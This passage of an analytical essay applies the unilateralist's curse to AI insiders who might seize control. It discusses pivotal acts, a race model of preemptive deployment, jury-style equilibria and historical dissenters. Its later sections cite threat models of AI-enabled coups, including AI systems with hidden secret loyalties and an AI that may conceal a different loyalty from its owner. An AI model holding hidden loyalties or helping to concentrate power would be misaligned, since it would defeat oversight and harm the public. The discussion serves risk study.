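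Both writers would rather nobody built such an AI, or that its builders gave it human morality instead of obedience to an owner. After the debate, Herd wrote that the warning against putting an elite in charge was compatible with the warning against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. He prefers a slowdown or a pause to either arrangement. He also says he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power if he weren't worried about misaligned AI, since having more competitors creates more chances for someone to build one.

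Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a very different answer to how many people should hold power. It estimates that the best number for reaching a nearly ideal future is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of coups and the kind of person who tends to win a struggle for control, all of which, according to the essay, would probably favour spreading power even more widely. The essay is about how good the future could become, whereas Herd is mainly worried about whether anyone survives. Someone could accept both views and want a few people to hold power during the dangerous period and many afterwards, which is roughly what Soares proposes.

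None of this gives an insider reason to think that he should be the one to take control. If several people could seize sole control, the one most willing to do so will probably get there first, and Herd's own premise is that this tends to be the worst of them. In the discussion below his earlier post, he concedes that the worst actor may be the one who carries out the pivotal act. He hopes that the first people with AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. But the argument for fewer hands gives no reason to expect this of the person who seizes control.

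### The harm done by planning to act

A plan to act alone can do damage long before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues that an AI company planning to shut down all rival projects by force would have to hire people willing to adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. They would distrust neighbouring institutions and find it hard to collaborate with them in good faith, so others would stop wanting to work with the company. He expects relations inside the team to suffer too. If the team did obtain a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could respond, which would make rash decisions more likely.

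In the discussion below the post, Critch says that nobody can build a project suited to such an act without causing fear and panic at other companies and institutions. He adds in his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), that such a plan makes rivals desperate to get there first. He also objects to the step from "somebody must prevent dangerous AI projects" to "an AI company must do it". People outside the companies can regulate them, and it matters who does the preventing. A government enforcing a law on AI developers may be as forceful as a company attacking its competitors, but the developers will have had some say in the law and some warning of it.

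One critic replied that the post lists the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting the world's major governments to act together effectively, which might be even harder. Critch answered that people who make this comparison consider only the act itself and forget the effects of planning it for years beforehand. That is a fair point about the harm such plans can do, but it doesn't settle which route is more likely to work.

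In his follow-up, Critch proposes a pivotal process instead of a single pivotal act. Many people and institutions would each take smaller steps that together make the world safe. He accepts that this takes more coordination and doesn't promise that humanity will manage it, but he claims it would create less dangerous relations between companies and armed forces than a single company planning to do everything itself.

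One of Critch's examples is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a distributed network of devices that would physically disable any infrastructure that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that a world dictatorship would have to run such a network, and he asked what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring. He argued that proposals often sound less frightening because they are vague, and that nobody can tell whether Critch has a gentler plan until Critch gives the details. Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many institutions doesn't make it gentle. But a system that many states agreed to run would differ from one that a single company imposed on them, even if the machinery were identical.

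Another defender of pivotal acts pointed out that "safer" can mean either that a particular actor is less likely to cause harm or that harm is less likely overall. When American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from a faulty test, but the lack of tests did much more harm. In the same way, a rule against pivotal acts might stop careful companies from causing a disaster without stopping the disaster from happening. The commenter expected cautious projects to be slower than reckless ones already, and thought that adding any unnecessary step for them was close to suicidal.

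Much of the disagreement depends on how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic. A third participant in the discussion of Critch's follow-up made this point, and guessed that planned pivotal acts had only about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. The commenter who brought up the COVID-19 tests thought that most of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying out such an act. If disaster is nearly certain, a desperate act does little further harm when it fails, but if disaster is less likely, a failed act could ruin a future that would have gone well. The case for an insider acting alone therefore depends heavily on his estimate of this probability, which he can't check against experience.

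### When waiting looks worse

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) that a developer can rationally move first even when expecting a bad result. In his model, two developers race to deploy AGI, and the winner gains lasting dominance over the loser. Winning is therefore close to taking control, though Tan writes about deployment, not coups. Let V be the value of a safe AGI to its deployer, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss from a catastrophe, which falls on both sides equally. Each side's AI has some chance π of being safe.

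If the actor leads, he gets the prize when his AI is safe, suffers the catastrophe when it isn't, and pays the cost of deployment:

π_self × V − (1 − π_self) × D − I

If he follows, he gets no prize and pays nothing to deploy, but he still suffers if his rival's AI is unsafe:

−(1 − π_rival) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives his reason to lead:

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

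Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It measures how much catastrophe the actor thinks he prevents by deploying his own AI before his rival can deploy a more dangerous one.

Suppose that the prize V is 100, the cost of deployment I is 10 and the loss from a disaster D is 500. The actor gives his own AI a 60% chance of being safe and his rival's 50%. Leading is then worth 60 − 200 − 10 = −150 to him, and following is worth −250, a 50% chance of losing 500. He expects to lose heavily either way, but he moves first because he expects to lose 100 less. Half of this advantage is the expected prize minus the cost of deployment (60 − 10). The other half is the saviour premium, which is the 10-point difference in safety multiplied by D.

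| Cost of catastrophe | Actor's view of the two AIs | Leading | Following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Equally safe (60%) | −150 | −200 | 50 |
| 500 | His 60%, rival's 50% | −150 | −250 | 100 |
| 5,000 | Equally safe (60%) | −1,950 | −2,000 | 50 |
| 5,000 | His 60%, rival's 50% | −1,950 | −2,500 | 550 |

If the actor thinks both AIs are equally safe, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect his choice, because he faces the same risk whoever deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. But a worse catastrophe gives him more reason to hurry once he believes his own AI is safer. In the example, he would deploy first even if a safe AGI were worth nothing to him, because the premium of 50 is more than the 10 he loses by deploying.

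Tan's actor wants the prize for himself, whereas the insider in the unilateralist's curse wants what is good for everyone. Such an insider would value a safe AGI whoever built it, count the cost of deployment whoever bore it, and care about the total harm from a catastrophe, not just his own share. If D now stands for that total harm and stays at 500, the advantage of leading becomes (V + D)(π_self − π_rival), which is 60 in the example and zero if the two sides are equally safe. A well-meaning insider therefore has a case for going first only if he is the safer of the two, though on these terms even a tiny safety advantage is enough.

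### If the rival might not move

Both versions compare only leading with following and leave out the possibility that nobody deploys. Tan explains that the race is already under way in his model, so he takes the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Because the two models make different assumptions about the other side, they lead to different conclusions about whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone.

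The well-meaning insider's choice depends heavily on how likely the rival is to deploy if he waits. Call that chance q, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys, which is worth zero. Leading is worth −150 to the insider and waiting is worth −210 × q, so he should wait unless he thinks the rival is at least 71% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe's harm, D, were 5,000, that threshold would be about 79%, and as D grows it approaches (1 − π_self)/(1 − π_rival), or 80%. A worse catastrophe therefore gives him more reason to go first if the rival is certain to deploy, but if the rival might hold back, he needs to be surer before he acts.

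Soares and Herd would probably say that q is close to 1 in the long run, because someone will build a dangerous AI eventually, but timing matters too. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AI rises with the time τ spent on safety research, with π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If both sides learn at the same speed, the rival can raise its chance from 50% to 60% by spending about a third more time on safety research. An insider who persuaded the rival to wait that long would eliminate his own safety advantage, and with it his reason to go first. If he rushed to deploy before the rival, he would cut short his own research and might lose the advantage anyway.

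Critch's warning also applies to q. If rivals learn that a company is planning to take control, they have more reason to move early and less time to make their own AI safe. This raises q and lowers π_rival, and the company can then cite both changes as proof that it was right to plan.

Tan suggests several ways to slow the race. Developers could put up money that they would forfeit if they deployed an AI without independent safety certification, or the winner could share the prize. Sharing it equally would remove the incentive to race if both sides thought they were equally safe, but would do much less about the saviour premium. In the original example, an equal split reduces the advantage of leading only from 100 to 45, because an actor who fears his rival's AI isn't mainly after the prize. Reliable monitoring could help more, by showing him that the rival is years away from deployment.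 But Tan recognises that if monitoring showed a rival was nearly ready, the side behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

### How the premium and the curse combine

The saviour premium comes from fear of a rival, whereas the unilateralist's curse comes from selection among mistaken estimates, although Tan says that his result formalises the curse. The premium can persist even with perfect information, because one side may really be safer, and in that case going first may even be right. The more harmful an initiative is, the fewer people mistake it for a good one, so the curse is less likely to lead someone to undertake it. In Tan's model, by contrast, a bigger catastrophe makes the actor more likely to move.

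They can still operate together. Suppose that several developers are equally safe, and that each is as likely to overestimate its safety advantage as to underestimate it. Each then has an even chance of believing itself the safest. If they are all well-meaning and think that somebody else is sure to deploy, each that believes this will try to go first. The chance that at least one does is 75% with two developers and 97% with five. If the typical error is ten percentage points, the most confident of the five will overrate its advantage by almost twelve points on average.

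The premium then magnifies the mistake. Multiplied by the 600 at stake in the example, an imaginary advantage of twelve points looks like a benefit of about 70 to the world. If the catastrophe would cost 5,000, it looks like a benefit of about 600. So the developer that goes first will tend to be the one that has most overrated itself, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the more good it will think it is doing. (These figures treat the errors as independent and unbiased. If people tend to flatter themselves, the chance that somebody moves is higher still.)

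Before an insider in this position adjusts for being the most optimistic about the initiative, he should lower his estimate of how much safer he is than his rivals, because everything else in his calculation is multiplied by that estimate. He could get help with this from someone outside the company who has examined both sides' safety work, but not much from colleagues who share his low opinion of the competition.

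Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about the atomic bomb because he thought the discovery was a threat to mankind, and Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that other physicists did the same. He decided to break his silence after war broke out. The bomb was no less dangerous then, but he had changed his view of what the Germans would do if he stayed silent, so his estimate of q, in the terms used above, had gone up.

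He later decided that he had overrated the German threat and trusted the United States too far. Both mistakes pushed him toward acting, because the first made waiting look more dangerous than it was and the second made his own side look safer. When he changed his mind, he could leave the Manhattan Project but not take back what he had told his colleagues.

However, his case is only one example, and it doesn't show how often fear of a rival turns out to be exaggerated. If the Germans had been close to building a bomb, the same decision on the same evidence might now look like foresight.

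## The case that the curse is overstated

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that the most alarming results apply only to people as naive as those in the basic model, who each act if their own evidence is favourable, without asking what it would mean if everyone else had held back. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, thought about what other physicists probably knew and what they might do with it.

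The argument comes from research on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes the rule that all jurors must agree before they can convict. Under this rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else has voted guilty. A juror who has seen some evidence of innocence may therefore decide that the others are probably right and vote guilty too. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict innocent people more often. The same mathematics applies to insiders, because any one of them can take control, just as any one juror can prevent a conviction.

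### Acting only when it matters

The post's set-up is like the earlier example of the red and green lights. Each person gets an independent signal, favourable or unfavourable, about a step that is equally likely to be good or harmful. Taking a harmful step is as bad as missing a good one, so everyone wants the step to go ahead if the evidence makes it more than 50% likely to be good. In one of the post's examples, fifteen people each get a signal that is right 75% of the time.

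If all fifteen follow their own signals, they will almost never miss a good step, because at least one of them is nearly certain to get a favourable signal. But they avoid a harmful step only if all fifteen signals are right. The chance of that is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, so they take a harmful step 98.7% of the time.

A thoughtful member of this group would consider only the case in which he is decisive because the other fourteen hold back. Under this rule they hold back only when their signals are unfavourable. A favourable signal multiplies the odds that the step is good by three, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. One favourable signal and fourteen unfavourable ones therefore leave odds of

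3 × (1/3)¹⁴

or about one to 1.6 million. So in the only case where his choice matters, he should do nothing, even though his own signal is favourable. Following one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, since anyone who knew that the others were doing it would do better to stop. (With only two people, the two signals cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either choice. The argument needs at least three.)

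It would not be rational for all fifteen to always hold back. If the other fourteen would hold back whatever their signals, a member with a favourable signal learns nothing from their inaction. His own signal is right 75% of the time, which is above the 50% threshold for acting, so he should act. Everyone else with a favourable signal can reason the same way, so the group returns to each member acting on his own signal.

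As with the lights, the way out is for people to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. Let a be the chance that someone with a favourable signal acts, and suppose that people with unfavourable signals never do. A colleague then holds back with probability 1 − 0.75a if the step is good and 1 − 0.25a if it is harmful. A person will be willing to randomise only if acting and holding back look equally good to him. For that, his own signal and the silence of his fourteen colleagues must exactly balance:

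3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]¹⁴ = 1

The solution is a = 0.145, so each person acts on a favourable signal about 15% of the time. A colleague's silence is weak evidence against the step, because most people with favourable signals also stay silent. It lowers the odds that the step is good by about 7.5%, compared with two thirds if the colleague always acted on a favourable signal.

Nobody would decide at random whether to seize power. People in this model randomise because all favourable signals are equally strong, so they have no other way to be more selective. When evidence varies in strength, they can instead use the stricter threshold described earlier, so that only those with the strongest evidence act.

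### How much careful reasoning helps

| How fifteen people decide | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step doesn't | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows his own signal | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| Each acts on about 15% of favourable signals | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One chosen person decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the chance of a harmful step and keeps it from climbing toward certainty as the group grows. In a very large group of careful people, the chance of taking a harmful step approaches 42% and the chance of missing a good one approaches 19%.

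A 42% chance of a harmful step is still very high, and the post's own verdict on rational unilateralists is that they are "still rather lousy". These fifteen careful people make more mistakes than any one of them would make alone. Armstrong allowed for this in 2012, when he pointed out that people with different roles might do better than people who all follow the same strategy. Putting one person in charge is the simplest way to give them different roles. (In the model with bell-curve errors, a careful threshold did better than one arbitrary decider, because someone with unusually strong evidence could still act on it. Here nobody's evidence is ever better than 75% reliable.)

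The careful strategy has another weakness, which follows from the same 2012 proof. When an equilibrium involves randomising, any one person can change how often he acts without worsening the group's expected result. If fourteen of the fifteen randomise at the equilibrium rate, the last can act on every favourable signal and the average error stays at 30.2%. The chance of a harmful step rises from 43% to 55%, but the chance of missing a good one falls from 18% to 5%. An insider who trusts his colleagues to be careful could conclude that he needn't be careful himself. If two people reason this way, the average error rises to 33%, and if all fifteen do, it returns to 49%.

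So far both mistakes have counted equally. If taking a harmful step is twice as bad as missing a good one, people should be two-thirds sure before acting. In a very large group, the chance of a harmful step then drops to 18%, while the chance of missing a good one rises to 54%. If a harmful step is more than three times as bad, a 75% signal is never enough to justify acting, even when only one person can act.

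An insider who shares Soares's view that inaction probably means disaster will consider missing a good step worse than taking a harmful one. If three people can act, and one gets a favourable signal while the other two get unfavourable ones, there is a 25% chance that the step is good. Each can then reasonably act on his own favourable signal if missing a good step is at least three times as bad as taking a harmful one. With fifteen people, it would have to be about 1.6 million times as bad for all of them to reasonably do the same.

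Bostrom and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their result is explicitly about people who each act on their own judgment, and their advice to allow for being the most optimistic member of the group is the same kind of reasoning the post recommends. Their statement that the curse "is lifted" for suitably rational people, which the post suggests is too generous, refers to people who know each other's estimates and have come to agree. The curse does disappear among such people, but the post is about people who can't communicate.

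Communication matters far more than caution. If the fifteen share their signals and take a majority vote, they go wrong only 1.7% of the time. The more careful an insider's colleagues are, the more he needs to ask them what they think. He could learn a great deal from their inaction if they always followed their own signals, but colleagues as careful as he is will mostly hold back even when they favour the step.

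*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) supports this. It adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model, and finds general conditions under which jurors do best by voting as their own evidence suggests. Unanimity then leads to fewer mistakes than any other voting rule. So a rule that lets one person settle the matter need not be dangerous if like-minded people talk first. But getting them to talk is difficult. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that requiring unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. An insider who needs nobody's agreement has even less reason to discuss the decision first.

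Some people do reason as the theory requires, at least in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many volunteers voted to convict against their own evidence. But even if every insider reasoned perfectly, a group that couldn't communicate would still take a harmful step about four times in ten.

### The record of people who acted alone

Even if the theory is right, following it might have made history worse. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* lists people who did a great deal of good by going their own way:

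- Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983
- Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis
- Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals
- Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom

The essay argues that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs in most areas of life, and that a general principle of conformity would further slow progress. It also argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should have to show what specific harm it would do.

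Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that, judged by history, it is "not at all clear" that the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm, since mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as important progress. In their 2013 draft, they wrote that the principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called embarrassing for their argument. The published version leaves Galileo out but keeps the case of Daniel Ellsberg.

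Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military situation in Vietnam was. Most others cleared to read them presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have had to conclude that he shouldn't leak them. But that vote would have excluded the people likely to value the information most, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, because they weren't able to leak it.

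Bostrom and colleagues would widen the vote to include outsiders like these, but outsiders can't judge whether to release information that they haven't seen. The 2013 draft suggests imagining how people would vote if they did know. The principle would then allow Ellsberg's leak, but it would also be much easier to abuse, because an insider who wants power can always imagine that a fully informed public would support him. People could at least check Ellsberg's judgment once they had read the papers.

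The Galileo case may not be an instance of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note that it is unclear how many others could have done what he did, and that the people involved may not all have been trying to promote the common good. A reader of the forum essay made the second point about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. It applies even more strongly to Schindler and Tubman, because the Nazis and the slaveholders didn't share their aims, so their disapproval was no evidence that a rescue would do harm. Semmelweis is a better test, because at least some of the doctors who rejected his advice presumably wanted their patients to live.

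### Why the record might mislead

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the record may look better than it is because people remember the successes. A list of heroes can't rule this out, since its author picked people who turned out to be right. A fair test would include everyone who defied their colleagues over some period and record the outcomes, but there is no such test in the essay or the paper. Bostrom and colleagues add that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. If so, acting alone could still have done good on balance, because a few enormous gains can outweigh many small losses. An insider can't assume the same about seizing power, where the failures could be the extreme cases.

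They also suggest that other pressures may have cancelled the curse. If scholars in past ages deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act too readily might have brought them closer to the right balance. In the model, the best threshold for five people was about 1.13. If fear of punishment already keeps each of them from acting on any estimate below that, they need no further correction. If they also adopt the principle and double the threshold, they will fail to take an action of value +1 about 58% of the time, compared with 5% before. The 2013 draft compares this kind of change to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

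The draft also suggests that past unilateralists may have been lucky. It would be surprising if people had won thousands of separate foolish bets, but the outcomes of the bets on science and innovation may have been linked, so that humanity in effect made one large bet and won it. If luck is the explanation, people should adopt the principle now, whereas if the curse was offsetting excessive conformity, adopting the principle helps only where that conformity has faded.

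Bostrom and colleagues think that it may well have faded in science, where people now win honours for being original and being first. The forum essay disagrees. It lists pressures that still discourage people from acting alone:

- the instinct to agree with a group
- loyalty to friends
- lawsuits and imprisonment
- the loss of funding or promotion
- the sheer difficulty of thinking of something better

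These pressures affect some insiders much more than others. An employee who wants to expose wrongdoing at an AI company could face most of them. A chief executive has much less to fear from inside the company, because he decides on promotions and funding. Within a faction that already plans to take control, loyalty and the instinct to agree encourage members to go ahead. So even if the essay is right that society is too hard on dissenters, that is a reason to make things easier for the employee, but it does little to show that the chief executive or the faction is too cautious.

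Armstrong defends another kind of unilateralist, the entrepreneur who backs an idea that most people think is worthless. Most people are usually right about such ideas, so the entrepreneur is subject to the curse and will probably fail. But discouraging entrepreneurs in general would be a mistake, because a market society depends on people trying ideas that others reject. This works largely because the failures are small. A bad product loses its maker some money and disappears. Customers choose whether a product spreads, so the good ones do.

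### Disclosing and seizing power

Galileo and Ellsberg also left the final decision to other people. Each took the first step alone but needed many others to agree before much could change. Galileo offered arguments and observations that other astronomers could check. Newspapers chose to print Ellsberg's documents, and readers could then make up their own minds about the war. One of the essay's readers similarly said that writing in general achieves nothing without a willing audience.

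In a small extension of the jury-style model, outside review prevents almost all the damage from the group's excessive optimism. The fifteen naive people can only propose a step, and fifteen outsiders with fresh evidence of the same quality decide by majority vote whether to approve it. At least one of the naive people still proposes a harmful step 98.7% of the time, but the outsiders approve only 1.7% of the harmful steps they see, and they approve 98.3% of the good ones.

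Real audiences are less reliable than this. They may be badly informed or all take their opinions from the same source. If the fifteen outsiders copied one person, they would be right only as often as that person, 75% of the time. Another reader of the essay sensibly concluded that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". People who form their own opinions and say what they think give a group more evidence to work with, so a norm against dissenting speech would weaken the vote that is supposed to protect everyone. The slogan is very close to Bostrom and colleagues' advice to comply in action and defy in thought.

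An insider who takes control removes the second stage. If he has misjudged how the world would fare under his rule, people who see the mistake no longer have the power to stop him. The mistake lasts until he notices it himself, which he failed to do before he acted. Soares's proposal that whoever acts should later hand power back would restore the check, but only once the person in control agreed that it was time.

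The same evidence can therefore justify speaking out but not seizing power. Suppose again that each insider's signal is right 75% of the time. If people can correct most of the damage from a mistaken disclosure, making it a third as bad as keeping something important secret, disclosure is justified when it is more than 25% likely to be right. Each of fifteen careful insiders should then act on about 27% of favourable signals. Together they will disclose 97% of what should be disclosed and about 65% of what should not, but by assumption the mistaken disclosures do less harm. If wrongly seizing power is more than three times as bad as wrongly holding back, none of them should do it on a 75% signal. These ratios are illustrative, and an insider who expects disaster unless he takes control will dispute the second one. But he would have to explain why he can't reduce the danger by warning people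 instead.

Some disclosures are nearly as hard to correct as a seizure of power. If scientists created an airborne form of HIV, they couldn't take back the details once people knew them, and *The Progressive* couldn't make the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb secret again after publishing it. Someone could then use the information to do harm without persuading anybody else. An insider who publishes a powerful model for anyone to run has also made a disclosure, and nobody can recall the copies. Calling an action a leak therefore doesn't settle whether others can still prevent or repair the harm, which is what matters.

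The essay's readers disagreed about whether new technology has made the historical record out of date. One wrote that acting alone may be good until it suddenly isn't, because humanity is entering a period in which an invention can end everything. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same, and that bronze, gunpowder and new trade routes had all frightened people without leading to really bad outcomes for humanity as a whole. The first answered that someone else would soon have invented the machine gun anyway, so its inventor mostly changed when it appeared, whereas a single invention might now permanently decide humanity's fate. The reply about past fears is a fair warning against assuming that the present is special. But humanity survived every step in the historical record and could still respond afterwards, so the record offers little guidance about a step that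 would end the chance to respond.

Of the people on these lists, Ellsberg is the closest to an AI insider, because he had privileged access and thought his colleagues were wrong to stay silent. The AI insider most like him is one who discovers a plan to take control and tells the public.

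## How many insiders could act alone, and how far they think alike

One person with access to documents can leak them, but taking control of a country has always required many people. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites the cliché that no person rules alone. A dictator can't collect the taxes or carry the guns himself, so he needs many people to cooperate, and each of them can refuse or later change their mind. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of coups, mentions a case from Ghana in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview. Soldiers seized power there, but so many people disliked how they governed that the soldiers eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government.

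A plan that needs willing helpers isn't a unilateralist situation. If one well-meaning person has a 15.9% chance of mistaking an initiative with a true value of −1 for a good one, the chance that a leader and the two helpers the plan needs all make that mistake, judging independently, is 0.4%. Needing helpers is a safeguard here because, in the reverse of the curse, each additional person makes the mistaken action less likely.

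The safeguard fails if the helpers don't know what they are helping with. Davidson expects a power grab to grow out of small steps that each look defensible, rather than an open proposal. He and Wiblin discuss Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. Many engineers and managers must have gone along with this, and Wiblin guesses that they did so gradually. Someone who agrees only to the next small step hasn't estimated the value of the whole plan, so their cooperation is no evidence that the plan is good.

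### Whether AI removes the need for helpers

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person, or a very small group, seize power without much human help. They name three risk factors:

- AI systems that replace staff or soldiers and are loyal only to the person in charge
- AI systems with secret loyalties that others would find hard to detect
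- exclusive access, for a few people, to AI that is far better than human experts at things like strategy and cyber offence

All three depend on AI much more capable than anything available when they wrote. The first two also depend on governments and armed forces using such systems.

Each factor reduces the number of people who have to agree. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people help to develop a frontier model, so anyone who tampered with it would risk a colleague noticing and reporting it. If obedient AI systems did all that work, there would be no colleagues left to report the tampering or refuse to take part.

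Estimates of how likely this is are guesses, as the people who make them acknowledge. Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, give estimates in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Their guesses range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. They offer no calculation, and they would give higher figures if small groups counted too.

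The story they tell to illustrate the danger depends on several conditions. Developers have to succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, while checking those goals remains so hard that nobody catches the plot. The group sees a tension here, because people who can't check an AI's goals can hardly be sure they gave it the right ones. One company also needs a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. So the story is only partly about the well-meaning insider of the unilateralist's curse, although the chief executive also wants the best for humanity.

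Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a figure he called "very made up". It covers coups by presidents as well as by companies. He reached it by supposing that two uncertain steps each had a 40% chance, though that gives 16%. He added that the total should perhaps be higher because there is more than one route. On 80,000 Hours he declined to name a figure and said only that he couldn't confidently put the chance below 1%. These estimates show that people who have studied the question take it seriously, but they don't establish how many insiders could carry out a coup.

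### Obstacles that remain

There are several reasons to doubt that any insider could take control alone. Davidson himself told AXRP that a company-led plot would face serious technical hurdles. Someone might invent a better test years later and find the loyalty hidden in an AI, so for a long time a plotter's best guess might be that he would get caught. Armed forces also use many different systems, have people who review them, and already worry about foreign spies, so it may be impossible to bring all those systems under one company's control.

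Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an AI that can hide its loyalty to its owner from everyone else might also be hiding a different loyalty from its owner. A company head who is 95% sure of his AI still faces a 5% chance of handing the world to a machine, and he has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson was not convinced, since the company might already have accepted a similar risk when it released the AI. He conceded that a plotter would probably need to spread his AI faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment would then hold him back. AI Futures Project makes the related point that, until the end, a coup by an AI loyal to the chief executive looks just like a coup by one that is using him. It hopes this will deter people.

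Wiblin asked whether people brought up in stable democracies would want to take control alone. Davidson replied that people seldom think about crimes that can't succeed, so the fact that they don't think about this one now is weak evidence of what they would think if success became likely. His best reason for optimism is that power is still widely shared. Almost everyone who has some power, including most employees of AI companies, would lose by letting one person take it all, and they have time to prevent it.

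If these obstacles hold, N is zero and the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise, although somebody could still do a lot of damage by trying. N depends on the safeguards in place at the time, so a list of job titles isn't enough to determine it. For example, N may be zero at a company that requires two people to approve every sensitive change.

### Counting the people who could

If the obstacles fail only for the head of the leading company, he might say that the curse is irrelevant to him because N = 1.

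The scenario from AI Futures Project gives him some support. It assumes a single company far ahead of the rest because, if several stayed close together, each would find it harder to act alone against the government and the public. This complicates counting the leaders of rival companies, since closer competition adds leaders but makes it less likely that any of them could succeed alone. Still, Forethought thinks the risk remains serious even with several similarly capable companies.

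A single leading project can also contain several people who could act. In the scenario, the American government puts the company under a committee, and a few of the committee's members consider grabbing more power for themselves. Davidson would add the head of state, who could do much of what he wanted openly by claiming the authority to do it. Each of these people would put somebody different in charge, so the model fits them only roughly. Members of a faction count as separate actors unless they need each other to succeed.

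The count should also include people who hold the same post one after another. If one holder decides not to seize power, the next can still do so, and a successful seizure ends the series. If the step keeps a value of −1 and every new holder judges it independently, the one who acts will on average be the sixth or seventh. Later holders could learn from the restraint of earlier ones, if they knew about it. An outgoing leader might also choose a successor who thinks as he does, in which case the series contains fewer independent judgments than holders.

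An insider often won't know how many others there are. The count is fairly simple for leaks to the press, one of the examples Bostrom and colleagues give, because every outlet that has the story can publish it. For seizures of power, nobody knows the number. In the model where a step starts with even odds of being good, the best threshold is 0 for one person and 1.13 for five. If an insider thinks it equally likely that he is alone or one of five, and the others would reason as he does, his best threshold is only about 0.2, close to the one for a lone insider. This is because if there are four others, one of them may well act whatever he does, so his choice matters mainly when he is alone.

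The N = 1 objection is partly right, because an insider who has good grounds for thinking he may be the only one who could act alone needs only a small correction. But he also has a strong motive to find such grounds, and the figure of 0.2 is still based on even odds that taking control would be good.

### One leader who keeps reconsidering

Even someone who is certainly alone can face the decision many times. Imagine a chief executive who could take control at any point during a year and who thinks it over once a month. If each month brought a completely fresh error, and he acted the first time his estimate came out above zero, he would be in the same position as twelve separate people. For a step worth −1, the chance that he acts at some point is

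1 − 0.841¹² = 0.87

compared with 16% if he decided once and never returned to it.

The 87% figure is an upper bound, because a person's errors persist from month to month. In December he has much the same temperament, advisers and picture of the world as he had in January. If any two of his monthly errors have a correlation of 0.9 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the chance that he acts within the year is about 31%, roughly the same as for two independent people. If his error never changed, the chance would stay at 16% however often he reconsidered.

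The danger comes from acting on the first positive estimate and ignoring the earlier negative ones. If he instead keeps a record and acts only when the average of all his estimates so far is above zero, the chance that he ever acts is only about 20%, even if his errors are independent from month to month. Most of that chance comes from the first month, when he has only one estimate. After that, a positive estimate has to outweigh all the negative ones before it.

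An insider may have good reason to give his recent estimates more weight, since the true value of the step can change with circumstances. But he should still be able to name the new fact that changed his mind. In the AI Futures scenario, the chief executive grows more convinced the more he discusses the plan with his AI assistant. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how someone could mistake the effect of repetition for new evidence.

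### When insiders share the same errors

Different people can also make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues say in a note to their 2013 paper that real people will probably have overlapping information, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex. Insiders at AI companies seem especially likely to have information in common. They read the same research, and Filan remarked to Davidson that they quite often move between companies, which makes it hard for any company to keep its methods entirely to itself. Presumably they also bring their assumptions with them.

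Armstrong expects opinions about rare catastrophes to vary widely, but that depends on people using different models. If they all learned the same model, their opinions will cluster, possibly around an error.

A simple way to represent this is to split each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of his own:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × individual part

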